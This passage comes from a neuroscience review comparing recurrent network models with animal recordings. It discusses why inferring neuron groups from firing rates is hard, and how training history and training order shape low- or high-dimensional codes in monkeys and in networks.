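Telling these apart requires knowing the connections, because groups may differ only in how their input weights match their readout weights, and recordings rarely provide either kind of weight. Hirokawa and colleagues did identify neurons that project to the striatum, but not the strength of each connection or where the neurons' input comes from. Barbosa and colleagues could not measure gains, so they inferred their groups from firing rates. A stronger test would be to silence one of those groups, which overlap in space and in the sounds they prefer, and check whether the animal fails in only one context.

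Training history is a further obstacle to comparing networks with animals. A network usually starts with random weights and sees every kind of trial from the beginning, while an animal brings a lifetime of experience and often learns a task in steps. Wójcik and colleagues suggest training history as one reason why their code became low-dimensional while Rigotti and colleagues recorded a high-dimensional one. Other laboratories often teach monkeys the parts of a task separately or in blocks, so information that becomes irrelevant may later matter again, and the animal has reason to keep it. In the XOR task, the width of the shape was never relevant, so the animals had no such reason to keep it.

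Earlier learning also affected how quickly the new colours joined the existing code. The neurons' responses to the rewarded combination matched across the two colour sets from the first stage, perhaps because the shapes were the same as before, but their responses to colour took weeks to align. Training order can affect networks in a similar way. The network trained on 20 tasks one after another formed less distinct groups for two contexts than one trained on all of them together. A network may therefore differ from a recording because of the order of training, even when the task is the same, and no experimenter can reproduce the full order of an animal's experience.
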